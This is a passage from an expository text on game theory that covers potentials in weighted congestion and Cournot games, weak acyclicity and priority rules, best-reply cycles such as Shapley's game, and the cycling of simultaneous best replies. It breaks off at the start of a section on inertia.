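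The argument depends on every user adding equally to the load. Consider a car and a truck choosing between two identical roads, where the truck adds twice as much to the load. Let each driver's cost be the delay multiplied by the vehicle's weight, 1 for the car and 2 for the truck. If the delay equals the load, sharing a road raises the car's cost from 1 to 3 and the truck's from 4 to 6. The increases are equal, so the gains around the four-profile loop cancel. If the delay is the square of the load, sharing raises the car's cost by 8 and the truck's by 10. In the loop where the truck keeps moving away and the car keeps following, the gains are 10, −8, 10 and −8. These add up to 4 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

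Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, determined which cost functions guarantee that these games have a potential. A set of cost functions guarantees an exact potential, whatever the players' weights, only if every function is affine (a constant plus a multiple of the load). Certain exponential functions guarantee a weighted potential instead.

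Improvement paths may be finite even without an exact potential. Milchtaich's 1996 paper proves that they are finite for players with different weights when each chooses a single road, everyone on a road experiences the same delay, and delays never fall as the load grows. Suppose there were a cycle, and consider the longest delay that occurs during it on any road whose load changes. That road has this delay when its load is highest, which happens just after a driver joins. The driver joined to reduce their delay, so the road they left had a longer delay. But the load on that road also changes during the cycle, which contradicts the choice of the longest delay. So the car and the truck cannot cycle even when delay is the square of load, and by the equivalence theorem their game has a generalized ordinal potential.

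### How general are congestion games?

Monderer and Shapley proved a converse to Rosenthal's result: every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that it becomes one if we describe its strategies as sets of resources. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof. We can build the resources from the earlier division of each player's payoff into $P(s)$ and $d_i(s_{-i})$, treating benefits as negative costs.

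The first part uses one resource for each strategy profile $s$. A player uses the resource for every profile that includes their chosen strategy, so all the players use the resource for $s$ only when they are playing $s$. Each player then receives a payoff of $P(s)$ from that resource. If it has fewer users, they receive nothing from it.

The second part uses one resource for each player $i$ and each combination $s_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Player $i$ always uses this resource. Each other player uses it unless they are choosing their own strategy in $s_{-i}$. Player $i$ is therefore its only user exactly when the others are playing $s_{-i}$. The resource pays $d_i(s_{-i})$ to a single user and nothing to two or more, so player $i$ receives $d_i(s_{-i})$ when the others play $s_{-i}$, and nobody else ever receives anything from it.

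The Prisoner's Dilemma needs eight such resources. Four yield 4, 3, 3 and 0 when both players use them, and the other four yield −3 or 6 to a single user. A game with ten players, each with two strategies, needs 6,144. The theorem means that Rosenthal's formula covers every finite game with an exact potential. These games need not involve anything like traffic, since most of the resources have no meaning outside the construction.

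According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, every finite game, even Matching Pennies, can be represented as route choice on a network if players may have different weights or different costs for the same road. If weights and road costs are the same for all players, only games with an exact potential can be represented this way.

### Cournot competition

Cournot's proprietors also have an exact potential when demand is linear. Suppose that firms choose quantities $q_1,\ldots,q_n$, the price is $a-bQ$, where $Q$ is the total quantity, and firm $i$ has costs $c_i(q_i)$. Its profit is $q_i(a-bQ)-c_i(q_i)$, and the potential is

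$$P(q)=a\sum_i q_i-b\sum_i q_i^2-b\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j-\sum_i c_i(q_i).$$

The terms of the potential that contain $q_i$ are exactly those in firm $i$'s profit, so a change in $q_i$ changes the potential and the profit by the same amount. The interaction between two firms appears as $-bq_iq_j$ in each firm's profit, but only once in the potential. This works because linear demand makes the interaction symmetric, even if the firms have quite different costs.

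In the earlier numerical case, with two proprietors, no costs and a price of 12 minus the total quantity, the potential is $12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2$. It reaches its maximum of 48 only at the equilibrium, where both sell 4. When they sell 6 and 3, it is 45. As they take turns choosing best replies, it rises to 47.25, 47.8125 and 47.953125, and each move closes three quarters of the remaining gap. If both sold 3, their profits would be higher than at the equilibrium, but the potential would be 45.

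Under the general law of demand that Cournot used, the game has an ordinal potential as long as both proprietors have no costs and sell positive quantities. If the price is $f(Q)$, the first proprietor earns $q_1f(Q)$ and the second earns $q_2f(Q)$. The product $q_1q_2f(Q)$ equals each proprietor's revenue multiplied by the other's quantity, so a proprietor who changes only its own quantity raises the product exactly when it raises its own revenue.

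With continuous quantities, a rising potential does not by itself guarantee that the process reaches or even approaches an equilibrium. If the proprietors can sell only whole units from 0 to 6, the game is finite and every improvement path must stop. The restriction to whole units also creates new equilibria where play can stop. Starting from quantities of 6 and 3 in the linear case, the first proprietor's best replies are 4 and 5, which both earn 20. If it chooses 5, neither proprietor can gain by changing its quantity, so play stops at a potential of 47. If it chooses 4, the second proprietor also moves to 4, and the potential reaches 48.

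## When do paths cycle, and can a game with cycles still settle?

A finite game without a generalized ordinal potential has at least one cycle, but the players may be able to leave it through a different improving move that leads to an equilibrium. Finite games therefore fall into three groups. Some have no cycles, so play always stops. Others have cycles, but the players can still reach an equilibrium from every profile by some improvement path. In the rest, some profiles have no improvement path to an equilibrium.

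A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. The term covers games without cycles, and also games with cycles as long as some improvement path leads from each cycle to an equilibrium.

### A cycle with a way out

In the last section, Matching Pennies had an added option E that was always the best reply. Suppose instead that both players receive 3 if they both choose E, and both receive 0 if only one of them does.

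| | H | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The only pure equilibrium is (E,E), but players who start at (H,H) and use best replies never reach it. At each coin profile, the losing player can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by moving to E, or to 1 by turning the coin. Turning the coin is the best reply, so the players cycle through the four coin profiles forever.

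If players may choose any better reply, the column player can switch to E at (H,H). The row player then gains 3 by also switching to E, and play stops at (E,E). This path requires the row player to move next. If the column player moves again at (H,E), its better reply is T, which returns play to the coin profiles.

So the game is weakly acyclic for better replies but not for best replies. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, use a similar game to separate the two properties. Milchtaich places them in a chain of four, each of which implies the next:

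1. Every improvement path is finite.
2. Every best-reply path is finite.
3. From every profile, some best-reply path reaches an equilibrium.
4. From every profile, some improvement path reaches an equilibrium.

The implications hold because best-reply paths are improvement paths, and because players can follow any finite best-reply path until it stops at an equilibrium. The converses are all false. When E always yields a payoff of 2, as in the last section, best-reply paths are finite but other improvement paths can cycle. When E yields a payoff only if both players choose it, improvement paths lead from the coin profiles to the equilibrium but best-reply paths do not.

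Some best-reply paths can also reach an equilibrium while others from the same profile cycle. At (E,H), for example, the column player's best reply leads to (E,E), while the row player's leads to (H,H) and the endless coin cycle. In a two-player game with unique best replies, whether a path from a given profile cycles can depend only on who moves first. Once one player has chosen a best reply, only the other can gain by moving, so the rest of the path is fixed. With three players, best replies can also lead out of a cycle after it has begun, as a routing example will show.

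### Why random play reaches an equilibrium

Suppose a finite game is weakly acyclic. At each step, we draw the next mover at random from the players who can gain, then draw one of that player's better replies at random. Every improving move then has probability at least some $\varepsilon>0$. If all draws are uniform and each of the $n$ players has $k$ strategies, we can take $\varepsilon = 1/(n(k-1))$.

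For each profile, take a shortest improvement path to an equilibrium, and let $L$ be the length of the longest of these paths. Wherever the players are, they follow the shortest path with probability at least $\varepsilon^L$, so they have at least that chance of reaching an equilibrium within $L$ moves. If they fail, they are at some other profile, where the same bound applies again. The probability that they are still moving after $m$ rounds of $L$ moves is therefore at most

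$$(1-\varepsilon^L)^m,$$

which approaches zero as $m$ grows. Infinite paths still exist, but their total probability is zero. Milchtaich gave this argument for best replies in his 1996 paper. He allowed the probabilities to depend on the history of play, as long as they never fall below a fixed $\varepsilon$.

In the example with E, the players can reach (E,E) from any profile in at most two moves, and each available move has probability one half. They therefore have at least a one-in-four chance of reaching (E,E) within any two moves, and from a coin profile they take six moves on average. In larger games, this lower bound can be too small to give a useful idea of the time needed.

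A game that is not weakly acyclic has a profile from which no improvement path reaches an equilibrium, so choosing improving moves at random cannot reach one from there either.

### Choosing which moves to allow

Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate weak acyclicity with an example based on internet routing. Three network operators send traffic to the same destination. Each can send it directly (D) or pass it to a neighbour (P). Operator 1 passes to 3, operator 3 passes to 2, and operator 2 passes to 1. Every operator most prefers a route through both of the others, then the direct route, then a route through only its neighbour. If all three pass, the traffic goes in circles and never arrives, which is the worst outcome for everyone. (The original game also lets operators pass traffic in the other direction, but they never gain by doing so.)

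The only equilibrium is DDD. The table shows a cycle of best replies, writing the choices of operators 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Profile | Move that continues the cycle | Move that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| DDP | 1 switches to P | 3 switches to D |
| PDP | 3 switches to D | none |
| PDD | 2 switches to P | 1 switches to D |
| PPD | 1 switches to D | none |
| DPD | 3 switches to P | 2 switches to D |
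| DPP | 2 switches to D | none |

If the operators take turns in the rotation 1, 3, 2, starting at DDP, they follow the cycle forever even though each keeps getting turns. In the rotation 1, 2, 3, they reach DDD on the fourth turn. They also reach DDD if we rank the operators and always let the highest-ranked one who can gain move next. Staying on the cycle would require ranking operator 1 above 3, 3 above 2, and 2 above 1, which is impossible.

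Milchtaich's 2026 paper calls such restrictions priority rules. A priority rule permits some improving moves and forbids others, but must permit at least one at every profile that is not an equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule eliminates all its cycles. In the routing game, we can permit only switches from P to D. Some operator can gain from such a switch at every profile except DDD, so play reaches DDD after at most three switches.

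The number of operators who send directly is a weak potential for this game. A function is a weak potential if, at every profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one improving move raises it, whereas a generalized ordinal potential rises with every improving move. In a finite game with a weak potential, players can keep making improving moves that raise it until they reach an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic. Conversely, every weakly acyclic game has a weak potential, namely minus the length of the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium, because the first move along that path raises it by one. In the example with E, this function is 0 at (E,E), −1 where only one player chooses E, and −2 at the coin profiles.

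A priority rule may restrict which better reply a player chooses. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) studies schedulers, which choose only who moves next and let that player make any improvement. No scheduler guarantees an equilibrium in the example with E. At a coin profile, only the loser can gain, so the scheduler must pick the loser, who may turn the coin every time.

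A scheduler may use the whole history of play to choose who moves, but Apt and Simon prove that it never needs to. Suppose we start with the set of equilibria and repeatedly add any profile at which some player has better replies and all of them lead into the set. If every profile is eventually added, the scheduler can ensure that play reaches an equilibrium by choosing that player at each profile. If some profiles are never added, every player who can gain at one of them has a better reply that leads to another of them, so the players can avoid an equilibrium forever under any scheduler.

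### Classes of games that can settle

Checking whether a large game is weakly acyclic can be very hard. Fabrikant and colleagues cite a proof by Mirrokni and Skopalik that the problem is PSPACE-complete for games with a compact description, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers have therefore looked for classes of games whose payoff structure guarantees weak acyclicity. In the table, "some" means that at least one path from every profile reaches an equilibrium.

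| Class of finite games | Improvement paths that reach an equilibrium | Best-reply paths that reach an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with personal payoffs, two roads | all | all |
| The same, two players | some | all |
| The same, any number of players and roads | some | some |
| Perfect information, one decision point per player | all | all |
| Perfect information, any number of decision points | some | some |
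| Solvable by eliminating strategies that are never best replies | some | some |
| Exactly one equilibrium in every subgame | some | some |
| Best replies that rise (or fall) with the total of the others' choices | some | all |

### Drivers with different preferences

Rosenthal's congestion games have an exact potential because everyone on a road experiences the same delay. In Milchtaich's 1996 model, each driver chooses one road, but drivers on the same road can receive different payoffs. A driver's payoff from a road never rises as more drivers use that road.

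With two roads, all improvement paths are finite. If there were a cycle, some driver's switch would bring road 2 to its highest number of users. That driver prefers road 2 at its most crowded to road 1 at its emptiest. At every other point in the cycle, road 2 is at least as attractive and road 1 is no more attractive, so the driver never switches back. This is a contradiction, because a cycle would have to return the driver to road 1.

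With two drivers and three or more roads, improvement paths can cycle but best-reply paths cannot. Neither driver's payoff can rise forever, so one of them must eventually move onto the other's road. If the other driver then leaves, the shared road becomes less crowded and no other road becomes emptier. The driver who stayed is still using a best reply, so play stops.

With three drivers and three roads, even best replies can cycle. In a rescaled version of Milchtaich's example, each driver has a favourite road and a fallback. The favourite gives a driver a payoff of 4 when alone and −2 when sharing with one other driver. The fallback gives 2 and −1 in the same cases, and the remaining road always gives much less. Driver 1's favourite is road 3 and fallback is road 2, driver 2's are roads 1 and 3, and driver 3's are roads 2 and 1.

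| Roads used by drivers 1, 2 and 3 | Move that continues the cycle | Move that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | driver 1 to road 3 | driver 2 to road 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | driver 2 to road 3 | driver 3 to road 2 |
| 3, 3, 1 | driver 3 to road 2 | driver 1 to road 2 |
| 3, 3, 2 | driver 1 to road 2 | driver 2 to road 1 |
| 2, 3, 2 | driver 2 to road 1 | driver 3 to road 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | driver 3 to road 1 | driver 1 to road 3 |

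Every move in the table is a best reply. The moves in the last column lead alternately to an equilibrium where each of the three drivers is alone on their fallback and receives 2, and to one where each is alone on their favourite and receives 4.

Milchtaich proved that there is always a best-reply path to an equilibrium, however many drivers and roads there are. In the proof, one driver stays put until the others have settled. When that driver moves to their best road, only the drivers already there are worse off. If one of them leaves, the same happens on the next road, and so on. This chain stops because each driver moves at most once. A second chain may then begin when another driver moves to the road that the first one left, and it also stops. With $n$ drivers and $r$ roads, the whole path needs at most $rn(n+1)/2$ moves, or 18 for three drivers and three roads. Apt and Simon report a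 later result that best replies also reach an equilibrium if we rank the drivers and always let the highest-ranked one who can gain move.

These results assume that all drivers add equally to congestion. If drivers have different weights as well as personal payoffs, and there are at least three roads, a pure equilibrium may not exist. But according to *Congestion games with player-specific constants*, if drivers have equal weights and their delay functions differ only by a constant, the game has a generalized ordinal potential, so all improvement paths are finite.

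### Games with perfect information

In a game with perfect information, such as chess, players move in turn and see every earlier move. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to decide. Best-reply dynamics describes how players revise their plans between plays of the game.

The following game is similar to one in Milchtaich's 2026 paper. Player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 sees this choice and then goes left or right.

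| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **After L** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **After R** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose player 1 chooses L, and player 2 plans to answer L with right and R with left. Player 1 gains by switching to R. Player 2 should now answer R with right, but can also change the answer to L to left without lowering their payoff, because player 1 is no longer choosing L. Player 1 then gains by returning to L. Player 2 gains by answering L with right and can also change the answer to R back to left, which completes the cycle. Every switch is a best reply. If player 2 had changed only the answer to R in the first reply, the players would have stopped switching there.

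If each player has only one decision point, all improvement paths are finite. Suppose there were a cycle. It would include a decision point where the action changes but nothing changes further down the tree, so each action there would lead to a fixed outcome. The player gains from a change only if play reaches that point, so each change would lead to an outcome the player prefers to the previous one. The player could therefore never return to the original action, as a cycle requires.

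Nikolai Kukushkin proved in 2002 that players with several decision points also avoid cycles if they change their plans only where the change affects play. As a result, every profile in a finite game with perfect information has at least one best-reply path to an equilibrium.

### Eliminating strategies and restricting the game

Some games can be solved by repeatedly deleting strategies that are not a best reply to anything the other players might do. In one such game, several players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. Repeated deletion leaves only the number 1.

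Some games can be solved by repeatedly deleting strategies that are never best replies until only one outcome is left. Apt and Simon prove that best replies reach the equilibrium of such a game if the next mover is always the player who has gone longest without using a best reply. A player using a strategy that is never a best reply abandons it at their next turn and never returns to it. The players then behave as if that strategy did not exist, so the next strategy to be deleted also disappears from play, and this repeats until only the equilibrium is left. The same argument works for any order in which every player keeps getting turns.

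Play can cycle even in a game that can be solved by deleting dominated strategies, if one player never gets a turn. Suppose that player 3 always earns more from A than from B. Players 1 and 2 play Matching Pennies if player 3 uses B, but both always prefer heads if player 3 uses A. Deleting B and then tails solves the game. But if player 3 starts at B and never gets a turn, players 1 and 2 can keep switching between heads and tails forever.

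Fabrikant and colleagues found another sufficient condition, which is that every subgame we can form by deleting strategies has exactly one pure equilibrium. Each profile of the full game then has a best-reply path to an equilibrium. A game that meets this condition can still have cycles, as the routing game does when we include only the choices D and P.

Having more equilibria in its subgames can make it harder for a game to settle. A two-player game is still weakly acyclic if every subgame has at least one equilibrium. But Takahashi and Yamamori found a three-player game, with three strategies per player, that has this property and is not weakly acyclic.

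### Replying to a total

Best-reply paths always stop in some games where strategies are numbers and each player responds only to the total of the others' choices. Kukushkin (2004), in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*, proved this under conditions that make best replies move consistently in one direction as the total rises, either up (strategic complements) or down (strategic substitutes). For example, in Cournot competition with whole-unit quantities, the paths always stop if each firm's best reply falls or stays the same as its rivals' total output rises, even if demand is not linear.

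Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, extended the result to weighted totals. In one of his examples, the owners of neighbouring car parks each decide how much lighting to install. Light spills over to nearby car parks, so an owner needs less if the neighbours install more. The weights depend on distance, so any two owners' lights affect each other equally.

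This symmetry makes it possible to construct a potential for best replies. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s choice and $s_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}x_j$ the weighted total of the others' choices, where $\alpha_{ij}=\alpha_{ji}$. The weights may be positive or negative, but each player's best reply must not fall as $s_i$ rises. The potential has the form

$$P(x)=\sum_{i<j}\alpha_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_iG_i(x_i).$$

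The terms of $P$ that contain $x_i$ are $x_is_i+G_i(x_i)$. Kukushkin constructs $G_i$ so that their sum is highest at player $i$'s best reply to $s_i$. Moving to a best reply then raises $P$, unless the player starts from a strategy that is never a best reply. Each player can leave such a strategy only once, so these moves cannot create a cycle.

Smaller improvements may not raise $P$, and they can cycle, as they do in the version of Matching Pennies where E always gives a payoff of 2. If we number the strategies 0, 1 and 2, with E as 2, the best reply is always E, so its number never falls as the other player's number rises.

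Many applied models fall outside these classes. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies players who build a communication network by paying for links at particular times. Each player wants to reach all the others in few steps while paying for few links. The game always has an equilibrium, in which every pair has a direct link at the same time. But if links are expensive enough, three players can repeatedly add and remove links to the same fourth player, returning to the starting network after six best replies. It is still an open question whether some best-reply path always leads to an equilibrium.

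### Cycles with no way out

A game can have an equilibrium that players cannot reach from some profiles. Suppose that in the example with E, both players receive −2 instead of 0 when only one of them chooses E. (E,E) is still an equilibrium, but the loser at a coin profile can no longer gain by moving to E. Players who start at a coin profile therefore cycle forever, even if they may choose any better reply.

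In a two-player game, such a trap can exist alongside a pure equilibrium only if both players have at least three strategies. Suppose the row player has only two, T and B, and (T,c) is an equilibrium. If play keeps moving, the row player must eventually switch to T. If the column player can then gain by moving, c is a best reply and leads to the equilibrium. Otherwise neither player can gain, so play has stopped at an equilibrium.

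A game may also have no pure equilibrium at all. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with three strategies for each player that has become the standard example. One version has these payoffs:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |

From (A,X), the column player gains by moving to Y, and the row player then gains by moving to B. The column player then moves to Z, the row player to C, the column player to X, and the row player back to A. Each of the six profiles in this cycle has only one improving move, which leads to the next. From the other three profiles, every improving move leads onto the cycle.

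Shapley used his game to show that fictitious play does not always converge. The players go through the same six profiles but stay at each one longer than at the one before. With the payoffs above, each stay eventually lasts about two and a half times as long as the previous one, so by the time it ends it makes up about 60% of the whole record. The records therefore never converge to the game's only equilibrium, in which both players choose each strategy with probability one third.

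The six profiles form what Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta called a sink equilibrium. This is a set of profiles in which improving moves can take players from any profile to any other, but never out of the set. A pure Nash equilibrium without ties is a sink equilibrium with one profile. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and by the earlier argument about random moves, play eventually enters one with probability one. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when each of its sink equilibria is a single profile.

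### Which cycles are stable in continuous time?

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) determined which cycles persist under two continuous-time processes. In both, players keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned against the others' play so far. Under continuous-time best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play, each player uses the strategy with the highest total. Under replicator dynamics, each player randomises with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals, so a strategy's probability grows when it earns more than the player's current average.

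A cycle is stable if play from a whole region of starting points follows it and approaches the same long-run pattern. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under one process exactly when it is stable under the other. As the strategies' total payoffs grow, the gaps between them usually grow too, so a player under replicator dynamics chooses the strategy with the highest total almost all the time.

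They also give a test for stability. For each switch on the cycle, a matrix converts the totals at the previous switch into the totals at this one. The product of these matrices gives the effect of a complete lap. If the cycle is stable, the product's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1, and the corresponding eigenvector describes totals that lead the players round the cycle. The totals and the time spent at each profile grow by a factor equal to this eigenvalue on each lap. In the version of Shapley's game above, the factor is about 270.

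A cycle is stable under both processes, whatever the sizes of the payoffs, if it has more than four profiles and no other moves lead away from it. Shapley's game has such a cycle. The routing cycle does not qualify because some of its profiles have a second improving move.

Cycles of four profiles are an exception. In Matching Pennies, players under continuous-time best-response dynamics follow the cycle forever, but the long-run pattern depends on where they start, and the totals do not grow from lap to lap. Each player's average play approaches half heads and half tails, as in fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a four-profile cycle persists in this way exactly when its strategies are those used in some randomised equilibrium. The coin cycle therefore persists in the game where choosing E alone pays −2. If both players show heads and tails equally often, they receive 0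 on average, and neither can gain by switching to E alone, even though both would receive 3 if they switched together.

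## What happens when players move at the same time?

The guarantees for common-interest and potential games apply only when players move one at a time. If all players switch at once, each to a best reply to the current profile, they can cycle forever even when they always receive the same payoff as each other. This can happen in the three-by-three example from the first section.

Suppose the players start at (A,X). The row player's best reply to X is B and the column player's best reply to A is Y, so they move to (B,Y). The table shows where they go from there and where each player would have taken the game by moving alone.

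| Round | Profile | Payoff | If only the row player moved next | If only the column player moved next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A,X) | 1 | (B,X), pays 6 | (A,Y), pays 4 |
| 1 | (B,Y) | 5 | (C,Y), pays 7 | (B,X), pays 6 |
| 2 | (C,X) | 0 | (B,X), pays 6 | (C,Z), pays 9 |
| 3 | (B,Z) | 3 | (C,Z), pays 9 | (B,X), pays 6 |
| 4 | (C,X) | 0 | as in round 2 | as in round 2 |

From round 2 onwards, the players' payoffs alternate between 0 and 3, although the equilibria give 6 and 9. In each of these rounds, either player could have reached an equilibrium by moving alone, but because both move at once, each replies to a strategy that the other is giving up. At (C,X), for example, the row player moves to B, the best reply to X, while the column player moves to Z, the best reply to C, and they end up at (B,Z).

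We can measure what goes wrong. Suppose the players move from $(s_1,s_2)$ to $(t_1,t_2)$, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be what each would have gained by moving alone. The change in the shared payoff is then

$$u(t_1,t_2)-u(s_1,s_2)=g_1+g_2+I,$$

$$I=u(t_1,t_2)-u(t_1,s_2)-u(s_1,t_2)+u(s_1,s_2).$$

Both gains are positive, but the interaction term $I$ can be negative and larger in magnitude than their sum. At (B,Z) the gains are 6 and 3 and $I$ is −12, so the payoff falls by 3. If neither player's choice affected what the other gains by switching, $I$ would be zero and moving together would raise the payoff by the sum of the two gains.

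### Two paths at once

With two players, we can determine exactly when simultaneous best replies settle. The row player's new strategy depends only on the column player's previous one, which depended only on the row player's strategy the round before that. Play therefore splits into two separate chains, and in each chain the players move in turn. From (A,X), the chains are the two best-reply paths described earlier, one ending at (B,X) and the other at (C,Z). The profile in each round takes one strategy from each chain.

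*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) uses these chains to prove that two players in a potential game without ties end either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two profiles. Each chain ends at an equilibrium, as all best-reply paths in such games do. If both chains reach the same equilibrium, play settles there. Otherwise the players alternate between two profiles, each combining one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from the other, as (C,X) and (B,Z) do. In the example, play settles if it starts at one of the five profiles where the order of moves makes no difference, and cycles if it starts at one of the other four.

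The lecture slides for the University of Pisa's *Algorithmic game theory* contain a smaller case, the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but he prefers football and she prefers dancing. If he is at the football and she is at the dance, each switches to join the other at the same time, and they miss each other again. They would meet if only one switched.

### Cournot competition with many firms

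Cournot's proprietors took turns. Suppose instead that $n$ firms all choose their quantities at once, each replying to what its rivals sold in the last round. If the price is $a-bQ$ and each unit costs firm $i$ an amount $c_i$, the firm earns $q_i(a-c_i-bQ_{-i}-bq_i)$, where $Q_{-i}$ is its rivals' total. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives the best reply

$$q_i'=\tfrac12\left(\frac{a-c_i}{b}-Q_{-i}\right),$$

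or zero if this is negative. A firm cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit that its rivals sell.

Now let $x_i$ be the difference between firm i's quantity and its equilibrium quantity, and let $X$ be the sum of these errors. As long as no firm is at zero, the constants cancel and $x_i'=-\tfrac12(X-x_i)$. Adding these equations for all the firms, or subtracting one firm's equation from another's, gives

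$$X'=-\frac{n-1}{2}\,X,\qquad x_i'-x_j'=\tfrac12\,(x_i-x_j).$$

Each round halves the differences between firms' errors and multiplies the error in total output by $-(n-1)/2$, where $n$ is the number of firms. The size of this multiplier is 0.5 for two firms, 1 for three and 1.5 for four. The economist Reghinos Theocharis showed in 1960 that the process therefore converges with two firms, oscillates forever with three and moves away from the equilibrium with four or more.

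For example, suppose the price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 1. Best replies are then the same as in the earlier case with no costs and a price of 12 minus the total. The table shows each firm's output when all firms start at 2.

| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 2 | 0.375 |
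| 5 | 4.0625 | 4 | 5.4375 |
| 6 | 3.96875 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.015625 | 4 | 6 |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |

The potential explains why the threshold is three. In this example, a firm that moves alone by $d$ units to its best reply raises the potential by $d^2$. When several firms each move $d$ units in the same direction at once, each firm still adds $d^2$, but each pair of firms subtracts $d^2$. The potential therefore rises by $d^2$ with two firms (one pair), stays the same with three (three pairs), and falls by $2d^2$ with four (six pairs). In the first round of the table, each of the four firms moves by one unit, and the potential falls from 56 to 54.

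Four firms cannot keep moving further from the equilibrium, because output cannot fall below zero. In round 5, each firm's rivals together sell more than 12, so every firm's best reply is to sell nothing. Each firm then faces an empty market and sells the monopoly quantity, 6. The firms keep alternating between 0 and 6. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz prove in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that five or more firms with equal costs always approach this alternation, unless total output starts exactly at its equilibrium level.

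In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with linear demand and any mix of constant unit costs, simultaneous best replies always approach either an equilibrium or an oscillation between two states. If costs differ, a low-cost firm may keep selling throughout the oscillation. In one example, three firms alternate between selling nothing and selling 0.2 each, while a fourth with lower costs alternates between 0.1 and 0.4.

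None of this happens if the firms take turns. The potential that Yildiz gives for linear demand is strictly concave when unit costs are constant, because its quadratic part is $-\tfrac b2\left(\sum_i q_i^2+Q^2\right)$, so it has a single peak, at the equilibrium. A best reply that changes a firm's output by $d$ raises the potential by at least $bd^2$. Since the potential cannot rise without limit, the moves must shrink towards zero, and the firms converge to the equilibrium however many there are. Four firms that start at 2 choose 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 in the first rotation, and about 2.56, 2.53, 2.39 and 2.26 in the second.

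Theocharis's result troubled economists, who expected more competitors to bring a market closer to perfect competition. Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, points out that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had already published a more general version of the result in 1939. If every firm's best reply has slope $f'$ at the equilibrium, Palander's condition for stability is $(n-1)|f'|<1$. With linear demand the slope is −½, so the threshold is three firms.

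Puu thinks the paradox comes from a bad comparison. The question was what happens when many small firms replace a few large ones, but a firm with constant unit costs can expand without limit, so the model adds more potentially huge firms instead. When he gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, the instability disappears. The instability also depends on all the firms using the same decision rule. According to *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), extra competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions if firms use different rules. Experimenters have since tested the prediction in laboratory markets.

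### Simultaneous moves in random potential games

Simultaneous moves can cycle even in a game with a potential. To study how often they do, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues drew a potential value for each profile independently from the same distribution and used it as every player's payoff.

With two players, the cycle is the normal outcome. For any small $\varepsilon$, they prove that if the players have enough strategies, play enters a two-profile cycle within

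$$\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(3/4)}$$

rounds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This comes to ten rounds for a 95% chance and sixteen for 99%, and it doesn't increase with the size of the game.

The proof follows the two chains. At each step, a player compares the current payoff with a batch of new ones. The current payoff is the highest of at least as many draws as the new batch contains, so with probability at least one half, none of the new payoffs beats it and the chain stops. Both chains are therefore short, and in a large game they are unlikely to meet, so they nearly always stop at different equilibria.

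With three players the result reverses. In simulations with 50 strategies per player, play nearly always reached an equilibrium, as it did with 100 strategies and with four players. Each reply now depends on the latest choices of at least two others, so play no longer splits into separate chains, and mixing parts of two equilibria does not generally produce a cycle. There is no proof yet for three or more players.

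Both patterns persisted when the players' payoffs were highly correlated rather than identical. With two players and 50 strategies, at least 90% of games ended in a two-profile cycle once the correlation reached 0.9. With 500 strategies, a correlation of 0.75 was enough. Games with three players and a correlation of at least 0.9 consistently reached an equilibrium in under 100 rounds. Softmax policy gradient, a learning rule that gradually shifts probability towards better strategies, took roughly a thousand times as long and ended with slightly higher payoffs.

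These results are about typical games, and simultaneous play can still cycle in particular potential games with three players. Take the earlier example of three drivers, where one road's delay equals the number of drivers on it and the other's is always 2.5. If all three start on the first road, they all leave to save 0.5. Each would now face a delay of 1 on the empty first road, so they all come back. Similar players in a congestion game tend to make the same move at the same time, a regularity that a random potential lacks.

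### Inertia

The cycle between (C,X) and (B,Z) continues only because both players move in every round. Suppose instead that in each round each player independently revises with probability $p$ and otherwise keeps its current strategy. Game theorists call this inertia.

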